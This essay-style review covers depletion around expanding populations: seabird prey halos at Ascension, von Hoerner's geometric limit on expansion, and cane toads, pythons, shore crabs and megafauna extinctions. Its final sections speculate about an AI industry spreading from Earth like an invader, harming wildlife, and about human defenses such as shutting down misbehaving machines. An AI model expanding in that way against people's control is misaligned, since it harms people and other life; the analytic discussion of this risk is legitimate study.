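Weber, Richardson and colleagues tested this at Ascension Island in the tropical Atlantic, where Ashmole had developed his idea (*Direct evidence of a prey depletion "halo" surrounding a pelagic predator colony*, 2021). The island has about a million seabirds and no other colonies nearby. Observers on a patrol boat travelled 192 routes of about 14.5 kilometres each, counting seabirds and the flying fish that the boat startled into the air. They saw an average of 0.5 flying fish per kilometre close to the island and 7.0 more than 220 kilometres away. On a stricter statistical test, the depleted zone reached at least 154 kilometres from the island.

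Differences in the sea itself do not seem to explain this pattern. Fish numbers also varied with water depth and surface temperature, but much less than with distance from the island. Underwater mountains in the same waters attract large predatory fish, as the island does, but have no nesting birds. Weber and colleagues found no similar shortage of flying fish around these mountains.

The shortage could arise because the birds eat the fish or because the fish flee. Weber and colleagues estimated that about 24,000 boobies and frigatebirds, with their chicks, eat 10.7 tons of flying fish a day. In a simple model where fish move at random, this was enough to create a depleted zone within one breeding season. The real shortage near the island was more severe than the modelled one, either because the birds eat more than estimated or because some fish flee. Predation and fleeing both seem to reduce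 prey near an Arctic colony of thick-billed murres. Elliott, Woo and colleagues (2009), in *Central-Place Foraging in an Arctic Seabird Provides Evidence for Storer-Ashmole's Halo*, concluded that open-water fish moved away from the colony, while the murres depleted bottom-living prey on a nearby shelf but not on a more distant one. Over each season, the birds switched from large fish to small fish and then to invertebrates.

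New fish keep arriving at Ascension from the surrounding ocean, but not fast enough to restore their numbers near the island. Over a breeding season the birds eat an estimated 1,850 flying fish per square kilometre close to the colony. The open ocean holds only about 1,400 per square kilometre at any one time, so many of the fish eaten near the island must have come from further away. Each bird spends little time close to the island, but the sea within 10 kilometres has only a hundredth of the area of the sea within 100 kilometres, so together the birds still fish it heavily.

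The flying fish have not disappeared, and by the definition used here the water around Ascension is still liveable for them. The colony is still growing after conservationists removed the island's feral cats in 2006, and Weber and colleagues expect the depleted zone to widen as the colony grows. Masked boobies on Ascension already make longer trips and raise fewer chicks than those on St Helena, which has far fewer seabirds.

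Long trips out to sea therefore result from depletion near the colony and do not reverse it. Cities and ports can strain the land around them in a similar way, and so could launch sites on Earth. An expansion that no longer sent anything to or from its starting point would not deplete it in this way.

### How fast can new room open up?

Emigration relieves a starting point only if the emigrants have somewhere to go. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner asked whether space could provide enough room for a growing population. He found a limit even when he assumed perfect technology and ships that travel almost as fast as light.

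The limit follows from the geometry of a sphere. If an expander fills a sphere of radius R, its volume is (4/3)πR³. When the edge moves outward at speed v, the sphere gains a volume of 4πR²v per year. Dividing the gain by the volume gives the rate at which room grows:

3v/R

This rate falls as the sphere gets larger, because the surface grows more slowly than the volume. A population growing at a constant rate r outruns it when the sphere is larger than

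R = 3v/r

Von Hoerner used the 1972 human population growth rate of 2 percent a year, which gives a radius of 150 light-years. He estimated that a sphere of this size would contain about 30,000 habitable planets, and that a population growing at that rate would fill them all in about 500 years.

Faster growth brings the limit much closer. The table gives the radius for three growth rates and three speeds. The lowest speed, 10 kilometres per second, is roughly how fast rockets flew in von Hoerner's time. One AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

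| Speed of the edge | 2% growth a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 150 light-years | 4.3 light-years | 0.08 light-years |
| 5% of the speed of light | 7.5 light-years | 0.2 light-years | 260 AU |
| 10 km per second | 320 AU | 9 AU | 0.17 AU |

An industry expanding at rocket speed would hit the limit at about the distance of Saturn if it doubled every year, and before it reached any other planet if it doubled every week.

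Higher speed helps less than the table suggests, because it makes the sphere larger without raising its percentage growth rate. If the edge has moved outward from a point at a constant speed v for a time t, then R = vt and room grows at a rate of 3/t, which does not depend on v. Room grows by 10 percent a year after 30 years of steady advance, and by 1 percent a year after 300 years.

Past the limit, the expanding population must either grow more slowly or make heavier use of the places it already occupies, including the one where it began.

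The calculation assumes that resources are spread evenly through space, that each consumer always needs the same amount and that the growth rate never changes. The first assumption is false. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, counts 52 stars within 15 light-years of Earth and none within three. An industry that doubled every year would therefore have little inside its limit except the Sun's own planets, asteroids and light, though these are a large supply. Von Hoerner considered Freeman Dyson's proposal to surround the Sun with material that would catch all its light, now better known as a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors. It would supply about 6 × 10¹³ times the energy people used in the early 1970s. Energy use would have to double about 46 times to reach that level, which would take 450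 years at the growth rate of Western energy use at the time, 46 years with a doubling every year and less than a year with a doubling every week.

The second assumption is also questionable, because a more efficient industry can produce more from the same materials. Efficiency gains would postpone the limit, but they cannot continue forever if every product needs some energy and matter.

Even before the edge reaches its limit, people or machines in the middle have to get there. When von Hoerner wrote, the human population was growing by 200,000 a day, so ships would have had to carry away that many people every day to keep Earth's population constant. Wiley expects few people to be able to travel between stars. He argues that this would protect colonies from overcrowding or collapse in the home system, because few refugees could reach them. The same shortage of transport would prevent the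 colonies from taking pressure off the home system.

### If growth slows

An expander could avoid the geometric limit by growing more slowly. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum 2009) suggests this as one reason astronomers have seen no sign of civilisations that have spread across the galaxy. Exponential growth may be impossible to sustain, so civilisations that attempt it either slow down or collapse. Those that slow down could still settle other planets. At a growth rate of 0.1 percent a year, the radius at which growth outruns light-speed expansion is 3,000 light-years instead of 150.

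Human history since 1975 supports them in one respect, because it shows that population growth can slow well before a population runs out of room. Von Hoerner noticed that the growth rate had been rising, and calculated that if this continued the human population would become infinite in 2026. He did not expect that to happen, but he did expect a drastic change within a few decades, through either great effort or great suffering. World population growth has since fallen from 2 percent a year to less than 1 percent, largely because people have chosen to have fewer children. We can infer little from this about machines that do not raise families.

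Haqq-Misra and Baum give the !Kung San of the Kalahari as an example of an intelligent people who did not expand exponentially. Wiley replies that Western civilisation spread over much of the planet because it grew fast, while the !Kung San did not, so slow growers may end up with little territory. If some groups slow down and others do not, the fast growers will occupy most of the new places.

Slower growth also doesn't necessarily leave the starting point in better condition. In the logistic equation, a population stops growing at its carrying capacity, K, whether its growth rate, r, is large or small. R* depends on how consumers feed and die, not on how fast they spread. Wiley describes a scenario from the engineer Colin McInnes in which a civilisation grows exponentially at its frontier and limits its growth wherever resources run short. It could fill the galaxy in a few million years.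 Its home region would stop growing early, but only once it was full.

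## What do invaded regions look like where the invader has been longest?

In models and laboratory dishes, food is scarcest where an expanding population has fed longest. Biologists can look for the same pattern in invasions outdoors, because they often know roughly when a species reached each place. Here, the starting habitat is where the species first established itself in a new region, and the area around it is the oldest part of the invaded range.

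Researchers can compare long-invaded and newly invaded areas in two ways, as Kelehear and Shine (2020) explain in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*. They can survey both areas in the same season, but the areas may differ in food or predators for reasons unrelated to the invader. Or they can keep counting in one place as the front passes, but then the effects of a few dry years can be mistaken for the invader's. A result is more convincing when both methods produce it.

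### Cane toads in Australia

The cane toad is a large, poisonous toad from Central and South America. In 1935 Australia imported 101 of them from Hawaii to control insects in sugar cane, and released thousands of their offspring along the Queensland coast (Kosmala, Christian and colleagues, 2017, *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations*). Toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres. *Do invasive cane toads affect the parasite burdens of native Australian frogs?* reports that the invasion front advances 50 to 60 kilometres a year in the tropics and less than 20 in the south. After 90 years the toads are nearing the Pilbara region of Western Australia, according to SBS's *Cane toads almost reach the Pilbara*.

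Cane toads seem to become less numerous where they have lived longest. Freeland (1986), in *Populations of Cane Toad, Bufo-Marinus, in Relation to Time Since Colonization*, counted toads around permanent water in the dry season. In the lowlands of the Gulf of Carpentaria, their numbers rose quickly after arrival and stayed high for at least 19 years, with up to 2,138 toads per hectare on a single night. Around Townsville, where toads had lived for about 47 years, the average was 82 per hectare. Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the difference, but the Townsville toads were also smaller and in poorer condition, and fewer of the males were ready to breed. Toad numbers around Townsville were similar to those in Panama, where the species is native.

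In *Food and Parasitism of the Cane Toad, Bufo-Marinus*, Freeland, Delvinqueir and Bonnin (1986) compared what toads ate in populations of different ages to check whether the toads around Townsville had eaten most of their food. Toads in populations less than two years old ate more than toads in older ones. The amount each toad ate did not differ significantly among populations aged 3 to 47 years, so the Townsville toads were eating about as much as toads in much younger populations. Freeland and colleagues therefore thought food shortage was unlikely to explain the Townsville toads' poor condition. Worms and single-celled parasites were also uncommon in the oldest population, which left an unidentified microbe as a possible cause.

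For food that regrows, the consumer–resource model predicts an early drop in feeding followed by a long plateau, because members of a settled population eat only enough to replace themselves. But the toads' meals are only indirect evidence of how many insects were left.

In *The early toad gets the worm*, Brown, Kelehear and Shine (2013) followed one newly invaded area of tropical Australia for five years. They, too, found that the first toads to arrive ate more than toads in the same places a few years later. The first toads also grew faster and stored more energy. Brown and colleagues offer three possible reasons: there was more prey at the front, the first toads had left parasites and diseases behind, or they themselves differed from later toads.

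There is good evidence that the early toads were built differently from later ones. Kelehear and Shine dissected more than 1,200 toads caught near Darwin over three years, starting three years after the first toads arrived. Toads caught in the first year had narrower heads, and the females had longer legs, features that help toads travel. No marked toad stayed at the main site for more than a year, so each year's catch were newcomers. Some of the difference between early and later toads is therefore probably due to which toads were arriving, and not only to how much food remained.

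Competition among toads may be worst between the invasion front and the oldest areas. Near Darwin, toad numbers kept rising for about six years after the toads arrived, then began to fall in 2012. *Immune and environment‐driven gene expression during invasion* reports that, across Australia, toads in the middle of the invaded range have the smallest fat stores, and suggests that a wave of high density may follow some years behind the front, leaving less food for each toad while it lasts.

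### What happened to the native animals

Cane toads harm native wildlife mostly by poisoning predators that try to eat them. An expanding population can therefore ruin a place for some residents without using up anything they need, as an industry can with its waste.

Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, looked for lasting damage to two species of monitor lizard that can grow to 2 metres. They surveyed lace monitors at 21 sites along the east coast and yellow-spotted monitors at 24 sites across the tropical north. Some sites had no toads, while toads had been present at others for up to 80 years. One observer searched each site in the morning, afternoon and night for five days, and eight baited cameras recorded animals that the searches missed.

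Yellow-spotted monitors were common where toads had not arrived but scarce at sites with toads, and they showed no sign of recovery at most of the sites that toads had occupied longest. Lace monitors were about as common at sites with toads as at sites without them, apart from an unexplained dip where toads had been present for an intermediate time. Pettit and colleagues chose sites with present or past records of the lizards, so they may have missed places where the lizards had vanished long ago.

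The difference may depend on what else the lizards can eat. Lace monitors hunt in forests and climb trees, which keeps them away from toads. The surveys also found about twelve times as many small mammals on the east coast as in the north. Yellow-spotted monitors feed near water, where toads gather in the dry season. They remain common in a few places with toads and plenty of other food, including a fish farm and beaches where sea turtles lay eggs. A lack of small mammals cannot be the whole explanation, because yellow-spotted monitors were common at toad-free northern sites where the surveys found few mammals.

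Repeated counts at the same sites also show lasting damage. For *Chronic effects of an invasive species on an animal community* (2017), Doody, Rhind and colleagues returned to two tropical sites 12 years after toads had arrived. Three species of predatory lizard had declined by 71 to 97 percent in the first years, and none had recovered. The team found no trace of two of them in 630 kilometres of river surveys. A smaller lizard had increased about 500 percent after losing its predators.

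Other native animals coped well. *Frogs in the spotlight* reports a 16-year survey in which none of four native frog species had become less common by the end. Three reached their highest numbers after toads arrived. So a place can remain liveable for most of its animals while its top predators disappear.

### Tadpoles that eat their rivals

The toads have also changed since 1935. Australian tadpoles search out and eat the eggs and newly hatched young of other cane toads, which tadpoles in the native range rarely do. A female can lay more than 10,000 eggs at once, but *Choosy cannibals* (Crossland, Shine and DeVore, 2022) reports that tadpoles can destroy more than 99 percent of the eggs in a natural pond before those eggs develop into tadpoles.

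The tadpoles find the eggs they eat by detecting the poison that protects toad eggs from other animals. When Crossland and colleagues added the poison to water, tadpoles ate more toad eggs and also ate eggs of a native frog that they usually ignore. They readily ate newly hatched toads with or without the added poison.

Crowding is the most likely reason for the change. Toads are more numerous in Australia than in South America, and a tadpole that eats the next brood has fewer rivals for food. Tadpoles from across Australia are about equally cannibalistic, so the difference is between the invaded and native ranges, not between core and front. Cannibalism doesn't necessarily make toads scarcer, because the survivors have more food and may be more likely to reach adulthood.

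Invasion can also reduce cannibalism. People brought Japanese common toads to the island of Hokkaido about a century ago. In *A biological invasion reduces rates of cannibalism by Japanese toad tadpoles* (Crossland, Shine and Haramura, 2023), tadpoles from Hokkaido were less cannibalistic than those from the native range.

### Pythons in the Everglades

Burmese pythons come from Asia and have established themselves in southern Florida, probably from escaped or released pets. Unlike cane toads, they harm native animals mainly by eating them, and they can eat animals as large as deer. *Severe mammal declines coincide with proliferation of invasive Burmese pythons in Everglades National Park* (Dorcas et al., 2012) compares mammal sightings on night drives in the 1990s with sightings between 2003 and 2011. Sightings per kilometre fell by 99.3 percent for raccoons, 98.9 percent for opossums and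 87.5 percent for bobcats, and observers saw no rabbits in nearly 57,000 kilometres of driving in the later period. Mammals were more common where people had found pythons only recently than where pythons had lived longest, and most common outside the pythons' range.

Road counts are an imperfect measure, since animals may avoid roads or be harder to see in some years. Pythons are also very hard to find, so they may have arrived in an area long before anyone first saw one there. The counts could not show that pythons caused the decline, because disease or changes in water levels might have caused it.

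To test the cause directly, Robert McCleery and colleagues later released marsh rabbits with radio transmitters in the park and at sites outside it (*Marsh rabbit mortalities tie pythons to the precipitous decline of mammals in the Everglades*, 2015). Within 11 months, pythons caused 77 percent of the rabbit deaths in the park. They killed none of the rabbits outside it, where other mammals were the main predators. The experiment covered only one species, but it makes python predation the best explanation for the missing rabbits.

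### Shore crabs that run short of good food

An invader that eats most of the best food may eventually limit its own numbers. The Asian shore crab may be an example. Biologists first noticed it on the east coast of North America in 1988, in New Jersey, and its range soon stretched from Maine to North Carolina. In many places it reached 100 to 200 crabs per square metre, but some of these populations have since fallen by about half.

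*Mechanisms of possible self-limitation in the invasive Asian shore crab Hemigrapsus sanguineus* (Griffen, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) compared crabs at two sites 2.3 kilometres apart on the New Hampshire coast, where the species had been abundant for 20 years. Odiorne Point, which has more boulders to hide under, had about 25 crabs per square metre, while Fort Stark had about 8. Before the crabs arrived, the two shores had nearly identical plants and animals in similar numbers, but afterwards every prey species was less common at Odiorne Point.

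These crabs live mostly on algae but prefer animal food. Because they need to eat more when their food is poor, Griffen and colleagues used stomach size, adjusted for body size, to judge each crab's long-term diet. Crabs at Odiorne Point had poorer diets and smaller energy reserves. At both sites, crabs with poorer diets were less likely to be carrying eggs, and those that did carry eggs generally had fewer. They also put on more soft tissue, possibly because they were growing now to breed later.

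One would expect poorer diets and less breeding as food falls towards R*. But the study compared a crowded shore with a less crowded one and did not follow either through a decline. Mussels have become scarcer in the Gulf of Maine over the past 40 years, possibly because of climate change, and the crabs have been picking up more parasites. Griffen and colleagues therefore regard food shortage as one contributing cause.

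If a food shortage did reduce the number of crabs, their prey declined before they did. A fall in an invader's numbers can mean that it has already depleted its habitat.

### How often do invaders boom and then bust?

Biologists call a rapid rise in a population followed by a steep fall "boom and bust". The fall can happen because the population outgrows its food, as in the consumer–resource model, or because of disease, predators, bad weather or human control.

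Reviewers disagree about how often the populations of established invaders crash. In *Now you see them, now you don't!* (2004), Daniel Simberloff and Leah Gibbons examined reports of such crashes and suggested that they were relatively rare. Other reviewers consider them common. David Strayer and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that settling the question would take more long-term records and a clear numerical definition of a crash.

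Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, studied native waterbirds in the wetlands of eastern Spain. Hunting and pollution had left many of these wetlands nearly empty of birds, and legal protection then allowed birds to return. Wildlife staff counted the breeding pairs of 47 species in 53 wetlands from 1984 to 2023. Oro and Tirabassi used a statistical test to divide each series of counts into periods with different average numbers. They classed a series as a boom and bust if the averages rose to a peak and then fell.

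By this definition, 77 percent of the 102 records of abundant birds showed at least one boom and bust. But the definition includes quite modest declines. Oro and Tirabassi also looked for the classic pattern, in which

- the average starts below 10 birds a year,
- it rises above 50 for more than a year, and
- it ends at less than half of its peak.

Of the 102 records, 13 met this standard. The choice of definition therefore changes the share of records that qualify from about three in four to about one in eight, which helps explain why reviews disagree. These figures come from one group of mobile birds in recovering wetlands and may not hold for foreign species, but they show that native species can also boom and bust.

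The other 538 records were of scarcer birds, whose colonisations never became large enough to analyse in this way. These birds typically disappeared after a few years (4.3 on average). A review that starts from well-known invaders will miss most such colonisations.

The causes of the busts are mostly unknown. Rainfall affects food and water levels in these wetlands, but changes in bird numbers did not follow it. In four of the seven wetlands with enough data, the numbers of different species tended to rise and fall together, which suggests a shared outside cause. Only the slender-billed gull clearly moved back and forth between wetlands. Griffen and colleagues searched the literature on invasive animals in general for evidence that a species had limited its own numbers. They found only three studies showing that this was possible, and none traced the link from food to breeding or survival.

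### Does the place recover when the invader declines?

An invader may also decline because local enemies become better at attacking it. *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2015), which opens a collection of papers on soil microbes, describes how this can happen to plants. A plant that arrives in a new region leaves many of its diseases behind. As it spreads, it meets local diseases, and some of these become more harmful to it. The plant may then lose its advantage even though it has not exhausted the soil.

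North American woods show some evidence of recovery where garlic mustard, an invasive European plant, has grown longest. The plant releases chemicals that harm the soil fungi many native tree seedlings depend on. At the sites it invaded first, it now produces less of these chemicals, and the variety of soil microbes has partly returned. The evidence from other plants is less clear. A study in the Netherlands could not confirm any link between how long a foreign plant had been dominant and how soil life affected its growth.

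Native animals can also adapt. Lace monitors in areas with a long history of toads avoid eating them, and biologists have taught some wild yellow-spotted monitors to do the same by feeding them toads that make them ill but do not kill them. Learning to avoid toads protects lizards that survive their first encounter, but it cannot help a population that has already died out.

Native species do not always recover when an invader declines. In *Using a natural population collapse of an invasive species* (2019), Brown and Shine report that the number of cane toads at their study site near Darwin fell by 98 percent in 27 months, yet none of the 19 native species they monitored increased. Twenty-seven months is a short time, and some of those species may never have suffered much from toads. But Brown and Shine also point out that toads kill most of the top predators soon after they arrive, so a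 later fall in toad numbers does little to bring those predators back.

Doody and colleagues expect the predators' recovery to depend on lizards that survived elsewhere and passed on resistance to toad poison or a habit of avoiding toads. Their descendants would then have to spread back into the empty areas.

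## Why do expanding species often do least harm where they evolved?

St John's wort and the oxeye daisy are native wildflowers in Europe but invasive weeds in Australia. Cane toads are less numerous in South America, where they evolved, than in Australia. Expanding species seem more likely to spare the place they started from when it is their native range than when it is a region they invaded. Whether other expanding populations would spare the places where they originated depends on what protects a native range.

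### Enemies left behind

In the 1950s the British ecologist Charles Elton suggested that some species become invasive because they leave their natural enemies behind, which ecologists call the enemy release hypothesis. *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores* explains how a plant that escapes its plant-eaters and diseases gains an advantage over its new neighbours, which still have theirs. *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* extends the argument to animals that escape their parasites and diseases. Biological control applies the same idea by bringing in an invader's old enemies to suppress it.

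The consumer–resource model shows how much difference an enemy can make. In the earlier example, 40 consumers held a regrowing food supply at 20 units out of 100. Now add a predator whose births balance its deaths when there are 10 consumers to hunt. The predators multiply until they have cut the consumers to 10, and regrowth then matches consumption when

0.5(1 − R/100) = 0.01 × 10

which gives R = 80. The food stands at 80 units with the predator and 20 without it, although each consumer is just as good at feeding in both cases. With so much food available, the consumers would increase by 30 percent a year if the predators did not eat the surplus.

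Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, compared how much damage plant-eaters do to the same plant species at home and abroad. They examined the leaves of 16 herbs, all native to Europe and widespread in south-eastern Australia, at five European and seven Australian sites. Across 11,600 estimates, leaf damage was 6.55 times as high in Europe, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 14 times. All 16 species tended to suffer more damage in Europe, though the difference was statistically significant for only half of them.

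Plant species that had been in Australia longer did not seem to have lost more of their advantage against plant-eaters, although 16 species are too few to rule out a modest effect. But an earlier meta-analysis that Xirocostas and colleagues cite found that plants introduced less than 50 years ago had escaped more of their enemies than plants introduced 50 to 200 years ago. The earlier arrivals suffered about as much damage as they did at home.

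A plant can lose many leaves and still be common, so leaf damage alone doesn't show that enemies keep its numbers low. A better test would keep enemies away from a species in both its native and invaded ranges, and compare how much its numbers rise in each. *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* notes that few researchers have done this.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern* reviewed 248 tests of the enemy release hypothesis, of which 105 supported it, 101 questioned it and 42 had inconsistent results. Tests that compared a species in its native and invaded ranges tended to support it, while other tests, such as those comparing foreign plants with their native neighbours, more often went against it. Meijer, Schilthuizen and colleagues (2016), in *A review and meta-analysis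 of the enemy release hypothesis*, suggest that results vary partly because researchers have studied such different organisms. A newcomer can also meet unfamiliar enemies that it has no defence against. Elton himself raised this possibility, and *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release* examines it in an invasive spider.

Natural enemies therefore seem to do more damage to many species in their native ranges, but it is less certain how often this damage keeps those species scarce there.

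### Humans at home and abroad

Humans are the best-documented example of how one species' effects differed between its native range and elsewhere. *Homo sapiens* evolved in Africa and had reached every other continent except Antarctica by about 14,000 years ago. Each of these continents lost large mammals, but in very different proportions. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) gives the losses among mammals heavier than 44 kilograms, counted by genus, a group of closely related species. Most of the losses occurred between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. The last column of the table shows whether other hominins, the extinct relatives and ancestors of modern humans, had lived there before *Homo sapiens*.

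| Continent | Genera lost | Genera surviving | Share lost | Earlier hominins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 38 | 21% | Yes, for millions of years |
| Eurasia | 9 | 17 | 35% | Yes, in most areas |
| North America | 34 | 13 | 72% | No |
| South America | 50 | 10 | 83% | No |
| Australia | 14 | 2 | 88% | No |

In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) date most of the large-animal extinctions in Australia and New Guinea to between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar's large animals died out about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's about 600 years ago. Where no earlier hominin had lived, all well-dated extinctions happened around the time *Homo sapiens* arrived or later.

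Sites where people killed large animals in South America span about 10,000 years, so some species lived alongside hunters for a very long time before dying out. The extinctions mostly affected large animals. Of 57 plant-eating mammal species that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived, but few small animals or plants died out on the continents.

The usual explanation for Africa's lighter losses is that its animals evolved alongside hominins. Hunting skills improved gradually over hundreds of thousands of years, which gave prey time to adapt. In Australia and the Americas, animals with no experience of hominins suddenly met skilled hunters. Svenning and colleagues find the link with human history clear but say nobody knows what form the adaptation took. Animals that people hunt today tend to become smaller and breed faster, which may be a clue. Slow-moving animals, which are easy to hunt,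 may also have been more common outside Africa and Eurasia.

### Could climate explain the difference?

If a changing climate killed these animals, the pattern is little evidence of how expanding species treat the places where they evolved. The main objection to the climate explanation is that large mammals had survived many earlier ice ages, some colder than the last. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe continuously for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before disappearing from both.

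Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, tested the two explanations by comparing extinctions across 229 countries and regions. They calculated the share of large species each had lost, using records of 177 species of 10 kilograms or more that died out, worldwide or on one continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The best model using only climate explained 20 percent of the variation. A model using only whether *Homo* originated in a place, arrived there before modern humans or first arrived as *Homo sapiens* explained 64 percent. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13 percent of its large species, while Uruguay lost 78 percent.

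The 229 areas are not independent, since neighbouring countries share most of their animals and much of their human history. Sandom and colleagues corrected for similarity between neighbours, but there is still only one Africa and one Australia, so anything else that sets Africa apart could produce part of the same pattern.

Researchers still disagree about whether humans or climate mainly caused the megafauna extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 82 attributed the extinctions mainly to humans, 82 mainly to climate and 71 to both. Most of the others named no main cause. Studies of Eurasia and the far north usually favour climate, while global studies overwhelmingly favour humans. Counting papers doesn't settle which side is right, but comparing continents requires global evidence, and that is where the case for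 humans is strongest. However, the review also found that mainland Africa has received little attention, so the evidence is thinnest for the continent that matters most here.

### Did Africa's losses come earlier?

Africa may look spared because the count of extinctions starts too late. If early hominins had already wiped out the animals that were easiest to kill or outcompete, Africa would have suffered first, and only the tougher animals would have been left when *Homo sapiens* appeared.

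Giant tortoises fit this account well. They are slow, and hominins have eaten tortoises for a very long time. According to Svenning and colleagues, the largest species disappeared first from Africa, then from mainland Eurasia, later from Australia and the Americas, and last from many islands. This is roughly the order in which hominins reached these places.

*Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar early loss among predators. Faurby and colleagues analysed fossils of 88 species of meat-eating mammals from the past 4 million years, of which only 9 still live in the region. The extinction rate of species heavier than about 21 kilograms rose as hominin brains grew from less than 500 to about 1,500 cubic centimetres, while the rate for smaller species did not change. The researchers suggest that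 hominins drove large predators off their kills, which would have affected small predators less because they eat their prey quickly.

Forests were shrinking at the same time, and the decline in the fossils fits forest loss as well as it fits hominin brain size. Faurby and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence to separate the two. In Africa today, large species make up a smaller share of all carnivores where people have more influence, and climate and forest cover could not account for the decline seen in the fossils. In North America, which also lost forest but had no hominins, large species rose slightly from 34–37 percent of carnivores to 42–43 percent. These comparisons favour hominins as the cause, but modern people, who have livestock and guns, are a poor guide to the effects of hominins with brains a third the size.

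*Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* also attributes the loss of carnivores to hominins but argues that they competed by hunting, not by stealing kills.

East Africa's largest plant-eaters seem to have declined for reasons other than hominins. *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores* (Faith, Rowan and colleagues, 2018) examines the region's plant-eaters over 7 million years. The number of species weighing more than about a tonne began to fall 4.6 million years ago, over a million years before the first evidence of hominins eating meat. The only hominin known from that time was *Ardipithecus*, a small-brained animal without stone tools, according to ASU News' *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals* (2018). The decline did not speed up when better-equipped hominins appeared. Faith and colleagues attribute it to the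 spread of grassland, which replaced the trees and shrubs that many of these animals ate.

In *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (2026) also favour an environmental explanation for the decline in the diversity of Africa's largest herbivores. They modelled the history of 396 African species of hoofed mammals and elephants over 23 million years. As Africa became drier, extinction rates roughly tripled for animals of all sizes. The largest species were no more likely to die out than small ones, but they produced new species much more slowly. At the driest times, species under 45 kilograms produced new ones 2.2 times as fast as those over a tonne. Hunting may have contributed to some extinctions, but in this account it did not cause the long decline.

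Faurby and Faith may both be right, because Faurby studied carnivores and Faith studied herbivores. When Faith's study appeared, the ecologist Chris Johnson called it "pretty convincing" in Cosmos' *Ancient African extinctions*, but said that carnivores were the place to look for early hominins' impact. Faurby's explanation still does not fit the dates well, because its best model has hominins affecting carnivores for the whole 4 million years, while the earliest evidence of butchery is about 3.4 million years old. Hominins could have scavenged before then without leaving a trace, but the statistical support for such an early start is only moderate.

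Earlier losses therefore probably explain part of Africa's low count, especially for tortoises and perhaps for large predators. But they do not explain why elephants, rhinos, hippos and giraffes were still there when *Homo sapiens* evolved, or why most of them survived skilled hunters who wiped out similar animals elsewhere.

### What protected Africa's animals, and for how long

Disease may also have helped protect Africa's large animals. Parasites and diseases that had evolved with hominins could have kept human populations sparser in Africa than in places people had only just reached. This would be enemy release applied to humans, and the animals would have benefited in the same way as the food in the predator example above. Both Sandom's and Svenning's teams mention the idea, but neither tests it. Disease, adaptation by prey and earlier extinctions all predict the smallest losses in Africa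 and the largest where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin, so the continental pattern cannot show how much each contributed.

None of these explanations involves people treating Africa more gently because they came from there, or leaving its animals alone because hunting was better elsewhere. People hunted large animals in Africa too, and archaeologists have found kill sites of species that later died out. Africa lost an elephant species, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog during this period.

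The species that survived also became scarcer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used DNA, which carries traces of past population size, to reconstruct the past numbers of 139 large species alive today, and found that 91 percent had declined. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago on every landmass, including Africa. The study estimates that the total number and weight of large animals worldwide have fallen by 92 to 95 percent in the past 50,000 years. These estimates are indirect, because a population that splits into isolated groups can leave the same genetic trace as one that shrinks. Still, a continent can lose most of its large animals even if most of the species survive. By this report's definition, Africa was used but still liveable.

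Whatever protected African animals in the past is no longer enough. The black rhinoceros and the African forest elephant both survived the prehistoric extinctions and are now critically endangered. Animals that adapted to hunters with spears have little defense against rifles, and if disease once kept human populations small, medicine has since weakened that protection. Svenning and colleagues report that large animals are declining across much of the Global South but recovering in many richer regions. Europe's wolf population has grown more than 18-fold since the 1960s as people have become more tolerant of wolves. Today's losses seem to depend more on what people allow than on how long animals and hominins have lived together.

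### Which kind of starting habitat would Earth be for an AI?

An AI built on Earth would originate here, as humans originated in Africa, but life on Earth has not adapted to such an expander, and no natural enemy exists to limit it. Life here might also have much less time to adapt than African animals had with humans. Hominin brains took about 4 million years to triple in size, which is 160,000 elephant generations at 25 years each. If a machine industry grew from its first factories to a dominant position in 20 years, elephants and humans would have less than one generation to adapt.

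For most living things, Australia 50,000 years ago, when humans were first settling there, is therefore a better comparison for AI on Earth than Africa, where humans evolved. This does not mean that an AI would wipe out 88 percent of large mammals. Hunters wanted meat, so they killed big animals and left most small animals and plants alive. Mining for metal might also affect only some places and species, but covering land with solar panels would harm animals and plants of every size.

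The main objection is that humans can protect themselves without evolving. Within a few years, they can pass laws, secure their computer systems and shut down machines that misbehave. They also meet weaker AI systems before stronger ones and can learn from them, as some Australian lizards have learned to avoid toads. They can use some AI systems to find and stop others, much as biological control supplies an enemy where none has evolved. Even without these defenses, newcomers often fail to establish themselves, as happened in about half of recorded bird introductions.

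Living alongside Neanderthals and other early humans gave Eurasia's large mammals some protection when *Homo sapiens* arrived. Eurasia lost a much smaller share of them than the Americas did, but the mammoth, the woolly rhinoceros and the giant deer still went extinct.

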